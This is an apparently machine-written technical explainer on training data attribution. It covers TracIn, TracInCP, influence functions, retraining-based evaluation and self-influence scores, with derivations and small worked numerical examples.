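# TracIn and self-influence scores for training examples

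## What it means for one training example to influence a model

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. People use it to find wrong labels, choose training data and explain individual predictions. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, TracIn, which estimates how much each training example lowered or raised a model's loss, or error, on a given example. When the two examples are the same, the estimate is called a self-influence score, which practitioners use to search for mislabelled, unusual or memorised data.

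The word "influence" has several meanings in this literature, and two of them matter for TracIn. A training example can have a large influence in one sense and almost none in the other. Defining them precisely requires a few terms from neural network training.

### Gradient descent in brief

A neural network computes its output from an input and its parameters, a long list of numbers written here as a vector w. The loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model with parameters w does on an example z, such as an image with its label. The gradient ∇ℓ(w, z) is a vector containing the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way.

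Stochastic gradient descent repeats that move many times, with a few examples at a time. At step t the algorithm draws a minibatch Bₜ of b examples, averages their gradients and steps against the average:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ηₜ / b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the examples z in Bₜ

The positive number ηₜ is the step size, also called the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Training usually lasts for several epochs, so the same example comes up at several steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training. The initial parameters and the order of the examples are normally random, so two runs with different random seeds end at different parameters, even on identical data.

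### Removal and accounting

Let z be a training example and z′ a query example whose loss we want to explain. The query example may or may not be in the training set.

The removal question is how the model would differ had it trained without z. If w stands for the final parameters of the ordinary run, and u for the final parameters of a run on the same data minus z, the removal effect is

ℓ(u, z′) − ℓ(w, z′)

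A positive value means that the model does worse on z′ without z, so z helped.

The accounting question is how much of the total drop in the loss on z′ during training occurred at the steps that used z. The loss changes a little at every step. If each step uses a single example, each change belongs to exactly one example, and the changes add up to the total drop. The answer depends only on the run that took place, so there is no need to train a second model.

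The two answers can differ greatly when a training set contains duplicates. Suppose it has two identical photographs of a rare bird, and the loss on a third photograph of that bird falls from 3.0 to 0.5, almost entirely at steps that used one of the copies. Accounting attributes nearly all of the 2.5 drop to the pair. But if one copy is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model learns the bird from the remaining copy, so the removal effect of the deleted one is close to zero. Pruthi and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer accounting, since deletion makes each copy look unimportant even though together they matter a great deal.

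Duplicates cause a different problem for accounting. The first copy used in training may get most of the credit, because the loss is already low by the time the second appears. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that identical examples can receive scores that differ by several orders of magnitude. Since the examples have the same content, such a gap reflects only the order of events in one run.

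Most people who use attribution probably want to remove examples from a dataset, so they need to know how the model would turn out without them. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) accordingly treats retraining as the gold standard for evaluation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) considers an attribution method useful only to the extent that it predicts the results of training on other subsets of the data.

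TracIn estimates how much the training steps that used one example changed the loss on another, or on the same example in the case of self-influence. It approximates the change at each step with a dot product of gradients. Researchers nevertheless often judge it by how well it predicts the effect of removing examples from the training set. Hammoudeh and Lowd call its perspective "orthogonal" to that of methods that start from a changed training set. In their comparison of seven methods, TracIn is one of only two that do not estimate the effect of leaving an example out. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes TracIn's connection to removal as unclear, but still tests it by retraining, as it does the other methods.

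*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) also divides existing methods by whether they explain one particular run or the average over all the runs that the same algorithm might have produced. Accounting, as defined above, explains one run. Removal can do either. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses single-run removal, which leaves the example out of one step and replays everything else, whereas most retraining experiments average over random seeds.

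### The cost of exact removal

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how removing a training example changes the model. The method is to train once on the full dataset, then once more for each example with that example left out. For n examples, this takes n + 1 training runs, or 50,001 for a training set of 50,000 images.

The true number of training runs is much higher because of the random seeds. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds give different outputs on many queries, and the effect of removing one example is usually small compared with that difference. Bae and colleagues cite experiments in which the noise of retraining often obscured the effect of the removal, so each comparison needs many repetitions. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure an effect as the change in the probability that the model classifies the query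 example correctly. They calculate that estimating this effect for all n examples, with a standard deviation of σ, takes on the order of n/σ² runs. With 50,000 examples and σ = 0.1, that is about five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang reduce the number of training runs by using every run in every example's estimate. Their procedure, subsample-and-retrain, draws many random subsets of the training set, each with 70% of the examples, and trains one model on each. The estimated influence of a training example on a query example is the average accuracy on the query of the models trained with that training example, minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. These models provide the estimates for all examples and queries, so the number of runs grows with 1/σ² and no longer with n.

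Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models for each of two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. With 4,000 models, a given example is in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from the other 1,200. For these counts, their error bound limits the root-mean-square error to about 0.035, on a scale where an effect can range from −1 to 1.

Subsample-and-retrain estimates a slightly different quantity, the effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data, averaged over subsets and seeds. We can learn little from it about any one trained model. It partly fixes the problem with duplicates, because the other copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets, where the effect of the first copy becomes visible. But it still takes thousands of training runs, which is far too many for a large language model.

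### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose that training has ended at the parameters w* with the lowest possible average loss over the n training examples. At that point the examples' gradients balance, and their average is zero. Taking z away upsets the balance by ∇ℓ(w*, z)/n, and the optimum has to move until the remaining gradients balance again. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian H describes that curvature: it is the matrix of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every parameter. In a flat direction a small imbalance shifts the optimum a long way, and in a steeply curved direction it hardly shifts it at all. Multiplying by the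 inverse of H turns the imbalance into a shift of the parameters. A dot product with the query example's gradient then turns the shift into a change in loss:

removal effect ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(w*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*, z)

The formula needs only one set of parameters, but the matrix H is enormous even for a small network. It would have about 58 billion entries for the digit classifier in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, which has 240,000 parameters. In practice, software approximates the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient without writing out H.

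A more serious problem is that the derivation assumes a unique optimum that training has reached, and deep networks seldom meet these conditions. Many different parameter settings can fit the data about equally well, training commonly stops before it converges, and H can have directions of zero or negative curvature, where the argument about restoring a balance fails. Practitioners add a small constant to the diagonal of H to make it invertible, and use the final parameters of an ordinary run in place of w*. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss a 2022 analysis by Bae and others, who argue that the result then instead approximates the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what they were.

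The influence-function formula also ignores when an example was used in training, so it treats one from the first stage the same as one from the last, even if the model has since forgotten most of the first stage. TracIn needs neither the Hessian nor convergence, and it tracks the actual training run. But its estimate of how much an example changed the loss during training doesn't necessarily show how the model would differ if trained without that example.

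### Testing scores against retraining

Researchers usually compare rankings to test how well a method's scores predict the effects of removing training examples. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. If a method ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. The correlation depends only on order, so it doesn't change if a method makes every effect ten times too large.

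Park and colleagues built their linear datamodeling score on this measure. For one query example it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, often half of the data.
2. Train models on each subset with several random seeds, and average their results on the query example.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction of how well a model trained on that subset will do.
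4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual results.

The method's overall score is the average over many query examples. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets. For their CIFAR-10 image classifier, they trained with 20 seeds per subset, so this single benchmark took 2,000 training runs.

Leaving out half the data produces measurable differences, but it tests large groups of examples rather than individual ones. When Bae and colleagues left out one example at a time, the correlations dropped significantly for all the methods they tested. Because this happened to every method, noise in the retraining results is a more likely cause than a fault in any one method. The drop also means that a good score on large subsets is only indirect evidence about single examples, which are what matter when looking for wrong labels.

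Noise remains even with large subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026), which scores TracIn and three other methods, shows that this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero. With results averaged over R random seeds, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The Spearman correlation shrinks in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimate λ at 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and 0.19 for the language model BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. With the customary five seeds, a method whose noise-free correlation is 0.40 would show about 0.31 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on QNLI. Raw scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable,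 although methods tested on the same retrained models are affected equally. Vary and colleagues can correct for the shrinkage with as few as two seeds per subset.

The test assumes that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects, and using more seeds does not help when that assumption is false. With the two bird photographs, either one alone brings nearly the whole benefit and the second adds almost nothing, so no fixed pair of scores can predict the result both for one copy and for two. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that summing individual scores can discard joint effects, which a model of whole subsets can keep.

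How well TracIn predicts the results of retraining depends on how close the model is to convergence. In Bae and colleagues' experiments with networks close to convergence, influence functions predicted these results better than TracIn did. TracIn did better on two further tasks, in which the researchers corrupted 30% of the training targets and stopped after three epochs, far from any optimum. This fits the influence function formula, which assumes that the model is at an optimum. A low score for TracIn is harder to interpret. Its estimates of the loss changes during training may have been wrong, or they may have been right in a case where those changes differ from the effect of removing the example and retraining. Telling these apart requires comparing the estimates with the actual loss changes at each step.

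## How TracIn turns training steps into gradient dot products

Pruthi and colleagues begin with the exact loss changes during training and approximate them in stages, ending with a sum of gradient dot products at a few checkpoints. Each stage adds an assumption about the training run, and the scores become less reliable when that assumption fails.

### Idealized influence

Suppose that training takes T steps, from the initial parameters w₀ to the final parameters w_T, and that each step t uses a single example, zₜ. The idealized influence of a training example z on a query example z′ is the exact answer to the accounting question, the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that used z:

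Ideal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′)], summed over the steps t at which zₜ = z

In a ten-epoch run, each training example has ten terms in its sum, and their signs can differ. The example z is a proponent of z′ if the total is positive and an opponent if it is negative. Earlier papers used the terms "helpful" and "harmful", but Pruthi and colleagues wanted neutral words because the query's own label may be wrong. A proponent of a mislabelled photograph, for example, moves the model towards the wrong label.

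*TracIn* (Liu and Pruthi, 2021) illustrates proponents and opponents with a photograph of a zucchini and a seat belt, which the model should classify as "zucchini". Other pictures of zucchinis are proponents, and pictures labeled "seat belt" are opponents. A proponent need not have the same label as the query. A picture labeled "sunglasses" that contains a seat belt is also a proponent, because training on it pushes the model to distinguish zucchinis from seat belts.

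The idealized influences of all n training examples on a query add up to the total drop in its loss. Adding them up counts every step once, which gives

[ℓ(w₀, z′) − ℓ(w₁, z′)] + [ℓ(w₁, z′) − ℓ(w₂, z′)] + … + [ℓ(w_T₋₁, z′) − ℓ(w_T, z′)] = ℓ(w₀, z′) − ℓ(w_T, z′)

Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This is a telescoping sum.

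The proof is exact for steps of any size. But because it is only arithmetic, it would also hold if we credited each step to an example chosen at random. The credit is meaningful only if the example used at a step produced that step's change. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore state the definition for gradient descent without momentum. Momentum carries earlier gradients into later steps, so part of each step's change comes from examples used before it.

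In this report, a positive score always means that the loss went down. Some works, including the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), reverse the subtraction, so their scores have the opposite sign.

### The fundamental theorem of calculus

The fundamental theorem of calculus relates the total change in a function to its slope along the way. For a loss that depends on many parameters, it gives

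ℓ(w_T, z′) − ℓ(w₀, z′) = ∫ ∇ℓ(w, z′) · dw

where the integral follows any path from w₀ to w_T. Each small movement dw changes the loss by its dot product with the gradient at that point, and the integral adds up these changes. To take the dot product of two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add the results.

A training run moves the parameters in discrete steps, and we can join the successive points with straight lines to make a path. The integral of the loss gradient along one of these lines is exactly the loss change at that step. Idealized influence credits each of these changes to the training example that produced the step.

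The same integral can be divided in other ways. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) divides it among the parameters, and each parameter's share is its movement times its entry in the gradient. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) divides each update of a language model between the current gradient and the gradients the optimizer has stored from earlier steps. Mucsányi and colleagues compare TracIn with Integrated Gradients, which divides a model's output among the features of its input, such as the pixels of an image. The features' shares also add up to the whole.

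### From a loss change to a dot product

Idealized influence is impractical because it requires the query's loss before and after every step. We would have to choose the queries before training, or save the parameters at every step. Even then, the formula gives the size of each loss change without relating it to the content of the training example.

TracIn first assumes that the steps are small. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight line, so

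ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ℓ(wₜ, z′) + ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

This first-order approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss. For short steps, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the step's length, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

The next assumption is that training uses plain gradient descent, with one example per step for now. The update rule then gives

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = −ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ)

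Other optimizers, such as Adam, move the parameters differently and need a different expression here. Substituting this movement into the approximation gives the drop in the query's loss at one step:

ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, zₜ)

TracIn adds up these estimates over the steps that used z:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the steps t at which zₜ = z

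The dot product of two gradients equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on z′. It is negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are at right angles.

The dot product depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so an example with a very long gradient can get a large score for many unrelated queries. Pruthi and colleagues saw this with a text classifier, where misclassified training examples had high losses and long gradients, which made them strong proponents or opponents of many queries. The researchers removed these examples from the list of opponents to find a clearer pattern.

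The formula also works for quantities other than the loss. If the query has no label, its loss can't be computed, so Liu and Pruthi suggest using the gradient of the model's prediction score in place of the query's loss gradient. The result estimates how much each training example changed the score.

### A two-step example

Consider a model with a single parameter w, which predicts wx for an input x. Its loss on an example (x, y) is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and uses example A (x = 1, y = 2), then example B (x = 1, y = 0). The query is (1, 2), the same as A.

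At w = 0, A and the query both have a gradient of −2. The step on A moves w up by 0.1 × 2, to 0.2. At w = 0.2, B's gradient is 0.2 and the query's is −1.8. The step on B moves w down by 0.1 × 0.2, to 0.18.

| Example used | w before and after | Query loss before and after | Exact drop | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 0.2 | 2 → 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.2 → 0.18 | 1.62 → 1.6562 | −0.0362 | −0.036 |
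| Both steps | 0 → 0.18 | 2 → 1.6562 | 0.3438 | 0.364 |

A is a proponent of the query and B is an opponent. The exact drops add up to the total, 0.3438, but the TracIn scores add up to 0.364 because each score only approximates the exact drop.

The error comes from using the query's gradient at the start of a step for the whole step. As w moves from 0 to 0.2, that gradient changes steadily from −2 to −1.8. TracIn uses the starting value and gets 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. The integral is equivalent to using the average value, −1.9, which gives the exact drop, 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. The step on B is ten times shorter, and its error is 100 times smaller, 0.0002 instead of 0.02.

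The scores also depend on the order of the examples. At w = 0 the model already predicts 0 for B, so B's gradient is zero. If B came first, it would leave w unchanged, and both its idealized influence and its TracIn score would be zero.

### Dividing the credit in a minibatch

With a minibatch of b examples, we can still measure exactly how much a step changed the query's loss, but that change is the combined effect of all b examples. The parameters are updated only once per step, so there is no intermediate loss to measure between one example and the next.

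Hammoudeh and Lowd object to the simplest rule, giving each example an equal share, because it does not distinguish the examples that lowered the loss from those that raised it.

We could also add the examples' contributions to the step one at a time, but the change in loss credited to each example would then depend on the order. Suppose A and B from the example above are in one minibatch when w = 1. Their gradients are −1 and 1, so the average is zero and neither w nor the query's loss changes. A's half of the step would move w up by 0.05, and B's half would move it down by 0.05. If we apply A's half first, A lowers the query's loss by 0.04875 and B raises it by the same amount. If we apply B's half first, B raises the loss by 0.05125 and A lowers it by the same amount. Both orders give the true total of zero, and since the real step has no order, there is no reason to choose one over the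 other.

The first-order approximation avoids this difficulty. The movement of the parameters is a sum of b pieces, one for each example, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products:

ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′) ≈ (ηₜ / b) · Σ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the examples z in Bₜ

Each example now has its own term, whatever else is in the minibatch. The factor 1/b comes from averaging the gradients. Adding up an example's terms over the whole run gives the minibatch version of TracIn:

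TracIn(z, z′) = (1/b) · Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the steps t at which Bₜ contains z

At w = 1, this gives A a score of 0.05 and B a score of −0.05.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, reach the same division using the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing what a group achieves among its members. A member's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the members could join. For A, the two orders above give 0.04875 and 0.05125, which average 0.05. Wang and colleagues prove that if we replace the loss change with its first-order approximation, each example's Shapley value at a step is exactly its TracIn term.

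A more accurate version of TracIn keeps the next term of the expansion, which involves the Hessian of the query's loss. This term makes an example's credit depend on the rest of the minibatch, so an example usually gets less credit when the minibatch contains similar ones. Suppose a training step starts from w = 0 and its minibatch consists of two copies of A. TracIn gives each copy 0.20, but the step lowers the query's loss by only 0.38, and the more accurate version gives each copy 0.19.

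Another solution is to average the query's gradient along the step instead of using its starting value. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) does this for a model's outputs, keeping each training gradient fixed during the step. The shares then add up exactly to the change in the output, even with minibatches. This requires many more gradient calculations, at a series of points along each step.

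Several rules divide a minibatch's credit into shares that add up exactly to the total, but they can give different credit to the same example. This also limits how we can check TracIn. Pruthi and colleagues suggest comparing the actual loss change at a step with the sum of the estimates for its minibatch. A close match shows that the total is about right, but we can't use it to check the division within the minibatch, because there is no single correct division to compare it with.

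### TracInCP

TracIn still needs the parameters at every step and a record of the examples in every minibatch. In effect, we would have to replay the whole run. TracInCP uses only k checkpoints, with parameters c₁, …, cₖ:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(cᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(cᵢ, z′), summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

The derivation of this formula assumes that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, which is true if we save a checkpoint at the end of every epoch. It also assumes that the step size stays constant at ηᵢ between checkpoints. Each visit to an example then corresponds to one term in the sum. The gradients at the time of the visit are no longer available, so TracInCP uses those at the next checkpoint.

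The formula leaves out a factor of 1/b. If all the minibatches are the same size, leaving it out multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. But to compare the scores with an actual drop in loss, we have to divide them by b.

Pruthi and colleagues assume that training visits each example once between checkpoints, but they need this assumption only to show that the scores approximately add up to the total loss drop. Their experiments do not always satisfy it. For an image classifier trained for 270 epochs, they used a checkpoint from every 30th epoch, so training visited each example 30 times between checkpoints. Scores from so few checkpoints can still rank the examples, but their sum no longer estimates the total drop.

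Using a later checkpoint also changes the scores. In the two-step example, a single checkpoint at the end of training, where w = 0.18, gives A a score of about 0.331 and B a score of about −0.033. The total is 0.298, compared with an exact drop of 0.3438. A checkpoint at w = 0 would give A a score of 0.40 and B a score of 0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

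TracInCP ignores the order of the examples within a run. At each checkpoint it scores all the training examples with the same parameters, so identical examples always get identical scores, which TracIn does not guarantee. Pruthi and colleagues consider TracInCP an improvement on idealized influence in this respect, since the order would be different in another run. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that TracInCP's scores are closer to the average influence over many runs.

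But this makes TracInCP a less direct answer to the accounting question. Its score isn't computed from the steps that used z, so it would be the same if training had used z earlier or later in the epoch and still reached the same checkpoints. The score is also symmetric in z and z′, unlike idealized influence, which would be measured over different steps if the two were swapped.

With more checkpoints and smaller steps between them, the sum approaches an integral that theorists call the "loss path kernel". *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) describes it as measuring the similarity between two examples by comparing their loss gradients throughout training.

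### Scoring data that the model never trained on

The TracInCP formula uses z only through its gradient at each checkpoint, so we can calculate the score for any labelled example, including one outside the training set. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also interpret the score as an estimate of how much the query's loss would have dropped if training had visited z at each checkpoint.

TracInCP can score a new example C (x = 1, y = 3) at the final checkpoint of the two-step run, where w = 0.18. C's gradient is −2.82 and the query's is −1.82, so with a step size of 0.1 the score is 0.513. A training step on C would raise w to 0.462 and reduce the query's loss by 0.473. C is therefore a potential proponent, although its idealized influence is zero because the run never used it.

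The score describes one extra step at each checkpoint, with the checkpoints unchanged. If C had been in the training set, it would also have altered the later steps and checkpoints, so the score does not directly predict the result of adding C to the data and retraining.

Researchers nevertheless use such scores to choose training data for language models. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) started with a few examples of a task and looked for the examples in a pool of about 270,000 that would most improve a model at that task. Taken literally, this is circular, because the scores depend on checkpoints, which depend on the data chosen for training. The researchers therefore did a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and used its checkpoints to score the entire pool. This meant the model had never trained on about 95% of the examples being scored.

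Training on the top-scoring 5% often gave better results than training on everything. Xia and colleagues had adapted the TracInCP formula to Adam and replaced the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so this result does not test the plain formula. Longer answers tend to have shorter gradients, because the gradient is an average over all the words or word fragments in the answer. With plain dot products, the method strongly favoured short answers and chose worse data. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) also uses a warm-up run on a random subset, then combines the influence scores with a measure of how similar the training examples are to each other.

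Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, tested more directly whether higher scores lead to lower losses. They started from the same one-step derivation, but used only the gradients of the model's output layer, calculated before any fine-tuning. They sorted a pool of 197,196 examples into ten groups by score, trained a separate copy of the model on 500 examples from each group, and measured its loss on the queries. For the language model Llama-2-7B, training on groups with higher scores generally led to lower losses, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.86. Scores from *LESS* did about as well.

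These results support using gradient similarity to rank groups of new examples, even when training continues for many steps after scoring. They do not show that any single example's score is accurate, or that its size matches the drop in loss the example would cause.

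## Self-influence as an example compared with itself

The formula for self-influence comes from setting the query z′ equal to the training example z in TracIn. Both gradients in the dot product are then the same vector, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length:

Self(z) = Σ ηₜ ‖∇ℓ(wₜ, z)‖², summed over the steps t at which zₜ = z

The double bars denote the length of a vector. With minibatches, each term also has the factor 1/b. The TracInCP version is the one that people normally compute:

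Self(z) = Σ ηᵢ ‖∇ℓ(cᵢ, z)‖², summed over the checkpoints i = 1, …, k

### What follows from the formula

Self-influence is never negative, because the step sizes are positive and a squared length can't be negative. Every example is therefore its own proponent, unless its gradient is zero throughout. This is a property of the approximation, since the exact loss change can have either sign. In the one-parameter model of the two-step example, a step on an example with input x and gradient g lowers its own loss by exactly ηg²(1 − ηx²/2), and TracIn keeps only the ηg². If ηx² is greater than 2, the step overshoots so far that the example's loss rises, but its self-influence score is still positive.

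The only gradient in the formula is z's own, so the rest of the training set affects the score only through the parameters at which we measure that gradient. If similar examples have already taught the model to predict z, the gradient of z is small by the time training reaches it, and the score is low. The scores also take little compute, since each checkpoint requires one squared gradient length per example instead of a dot product for every pair.

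Self-influence is therefore only one term in the total change in an example's loss. In the two-step run, A's self-influence is 0.40, but the loss on A fell by 0.3438, partly because the step on B raised it again.

Self-influence scores limit how strongly two different examples can affect each other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the TracInCP score of z on z′ is at most √(Self(z) · Self(z′)). If z has a self-influence of 0.01 and z′ has one of 16, the score between them lies between −0.4 and 0.4. An example with low self-influence can be a strong proponent or opponent only of queries with very large gradients. But high self-influence doesn't imply an effect on other examples, because the example's gradient may be at right angles to all of theirs.

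### The score at a softmax output layer

In a classifier, the last layer's part of the score has a simple form. The layer receives a vector h from the rest of the network and multiplies it by a weight matrix W, which gives one number sₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities pₖ by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let y be the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. The squared gradient length then follows in three steps:

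1. The loss equals the logarithm of Σ exp(sₖ) minus the number s for the labelled class, so its slope with respect to sₖ is pₖ − yₖ.
2. Since sₖ is the sum of Wₖⱼhⱼ over the entries j of h, the slope with respect to the weight Wₖⱼ is (pₖ − yₖ)hⱼ.
3. Squaring these slopes and adding them up over all k and j gives ‖p − y‖² · ‖h‖².

Each checkpoint adds this product, multiplied by its step size, to the score. If the layer also has a bias parameter for each class, ‖h‖² becomes ‖h‖² + 1. Pruthi and colleagues use the same factorisation to compute scores between different examples faster, where the product becomes (p − y) · (p′ − y′) times h · h′.

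Suppose that a model with three classes outputs p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for an image, and that ‖h‖² = 10. With a step size of 1, the score depends on the label as follows:

| Label | ‖p − y‖² | Self-influence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.0168 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Second class | 1.6568 | 16.6 | 2.53 |
| Third class | 1.7768 | 17.8 | 3.91 |

Changing the label from the first class to the second makes the score about 99 times as high, so a wrong label stands out if the first class is correct. A later section examines how well the score detects wrong labels. Changing the label from the second class to the third makes much less difference, because the factor ‖p − y‖² can't exceed 2, whereas the loss has no upper limit.

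The other factor, ‖h‖², does not depend on the label. An image with the same probabilities and ‖h‖² = 40 would score four times as high. At a checkpoint saved before training, the predictions are close to uniform, so with three classes ‖p − y‖² is about 0.67 whichever label the image has. Differences between scores would then come almost entirely from ‖h‖².

Once the model has fitted an example, the example's self-influence score falls faster than its loss. If the labelled class has a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and ‖p − y‖² is at most 0.0002. Halving the remaining error roughly halves the loss but divides the score by about four. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes a "low-loss penalty" in all gradient-based influence scores, which causes examples that the model already predicts well to be overlooked.

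### Related scores

Several other scores also rank training examples by how hard or unusual they are, and they often put the same kinds of example at the top. They measure different things:

| Score | Formula | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | ℓ(w, z) | Error on z at one set of parameters |
| GraNd | E ‖∇ℓ(wₜ, z)‖ | Gradient length at step t, averaged over random training runs |
| Influence-function self-influence | (1/n) · ∇ℓ(w*, z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w*, z) | Estimated rise in the loss on z if z is removed |
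| Memorisation score | Pr(correct on z when trained with z) − Pr(correct on z when trained without z) | Gain in the probability of the correct label from including z |

**Loss.** Computing the loss requires no gradients, and at a single checkpoint the loss often ranks examples much as the softmax formula does. But two examples with the same loss and the same h can have different self-influence, which is higher when the model is confident in one particular alternative to the labelled class. Suppose that both examples have a probability of 0.4 for their labelled class. If the remaining 0.6 is all on one other class, ‖p − y‖² is 0.72. If it is spread evenly over six other classes, ‖p − y‖² is 0.42. Some researchers replace self-influence with the variance of the loss over training, which takes less compute and is discussed in a later section.

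Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proposed the **GraNd** score in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* for deciding which examples to leave out of training. They argued that leaving z out of a gradient step changes the rate at which the loss on another example falls by at most η times the product of the two gradients' lengths. A short gradient therefore guarantees a small effect on other examples, though the effect can also be small when the gradient is long.

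At one checkpoint of one run, GraNd and self-influence give the same ranking, because squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers. Averaging over runs can change the ranking. If one example has gradient lengths of 3 and 3 in two runs and another has 5 and 0, the first has the higher average length (3 against 2.5), but the second has the higher average squared length (12.5 against 9). GraNd averages over runs to describe the dataset, while self-influence adds up the steps of one run to describe a particular model.

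Paul and colleagues also defined a simpler score, EL2N, which is the average of ‖p − y‖ and so leaves out h. They removed half of the CIFAR-10 training images without reducing test accuracy, using EL2N scores from early in training averaged over ten runs. Scores from a single network worked less well. They first reported that GraNd scores computed before any training also worked, but withdrew this result after another researcher traced it to a software bug. Before training, the average GraNd score over random initial parameters should not depend on the labels.

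Setting z′ = z in the influence function formula gives self-influence as a squared gradient length weighted by the inverse Hessian. Along a direction with curvature λ, the weight is 1/λ. A gradient with a squared length of 4 gives a score of 40/n if it lies in a direction with curvature 0.1, and 0.4/n if the curvature is 10. In TracIn it would count the same in both directions.

This weighting makes an example's score depend on the other training examples. Take a linear model with two parameters and a squared-error loss, trained on 100 examples. Ninety-nine of them have the input (1, 0) and one has the input (0, 1). The average loss has a curvature of 0.99 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second, since only one example constrains the second parameter. If all the examples have the same error, their gradients have the same length, but the influence-function score of the example with input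 (0, 1) is 99 times as high as the others'. Mucsányi and colleagues consider it hard, and perhaps impossible, to say which approach is conceptually better.

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) uses a version of self-influence that measures the change in the labelled class's probability P instead of the change in loss. The gradient of P is −P times the gradient of the loss, so the score equals P · ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ. The extra factor P lowers the scores of examples whose labels the model has not fitted, because P is close to zero for those examples.

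Zheng and Jiang tested self-influence on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and found that the highest-scoring reviews were atypical. In the highest-scoring 10% of negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative reviews and 15% in the lowest-scoring 10%. Many other reviews had a score of zero.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines an example's memorisation score as the probability that a model predicts its label when trained with the example, minus the probability when trained without it. Both probabilities are over the randomness of the training algorithm, and the label is the one in the dataset, even if it is wrong. An example scores highly if models fit its label when they train on it but can't predict it from the rest of the data. If 95% of models trained with the example predict its label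 and 5% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.90.

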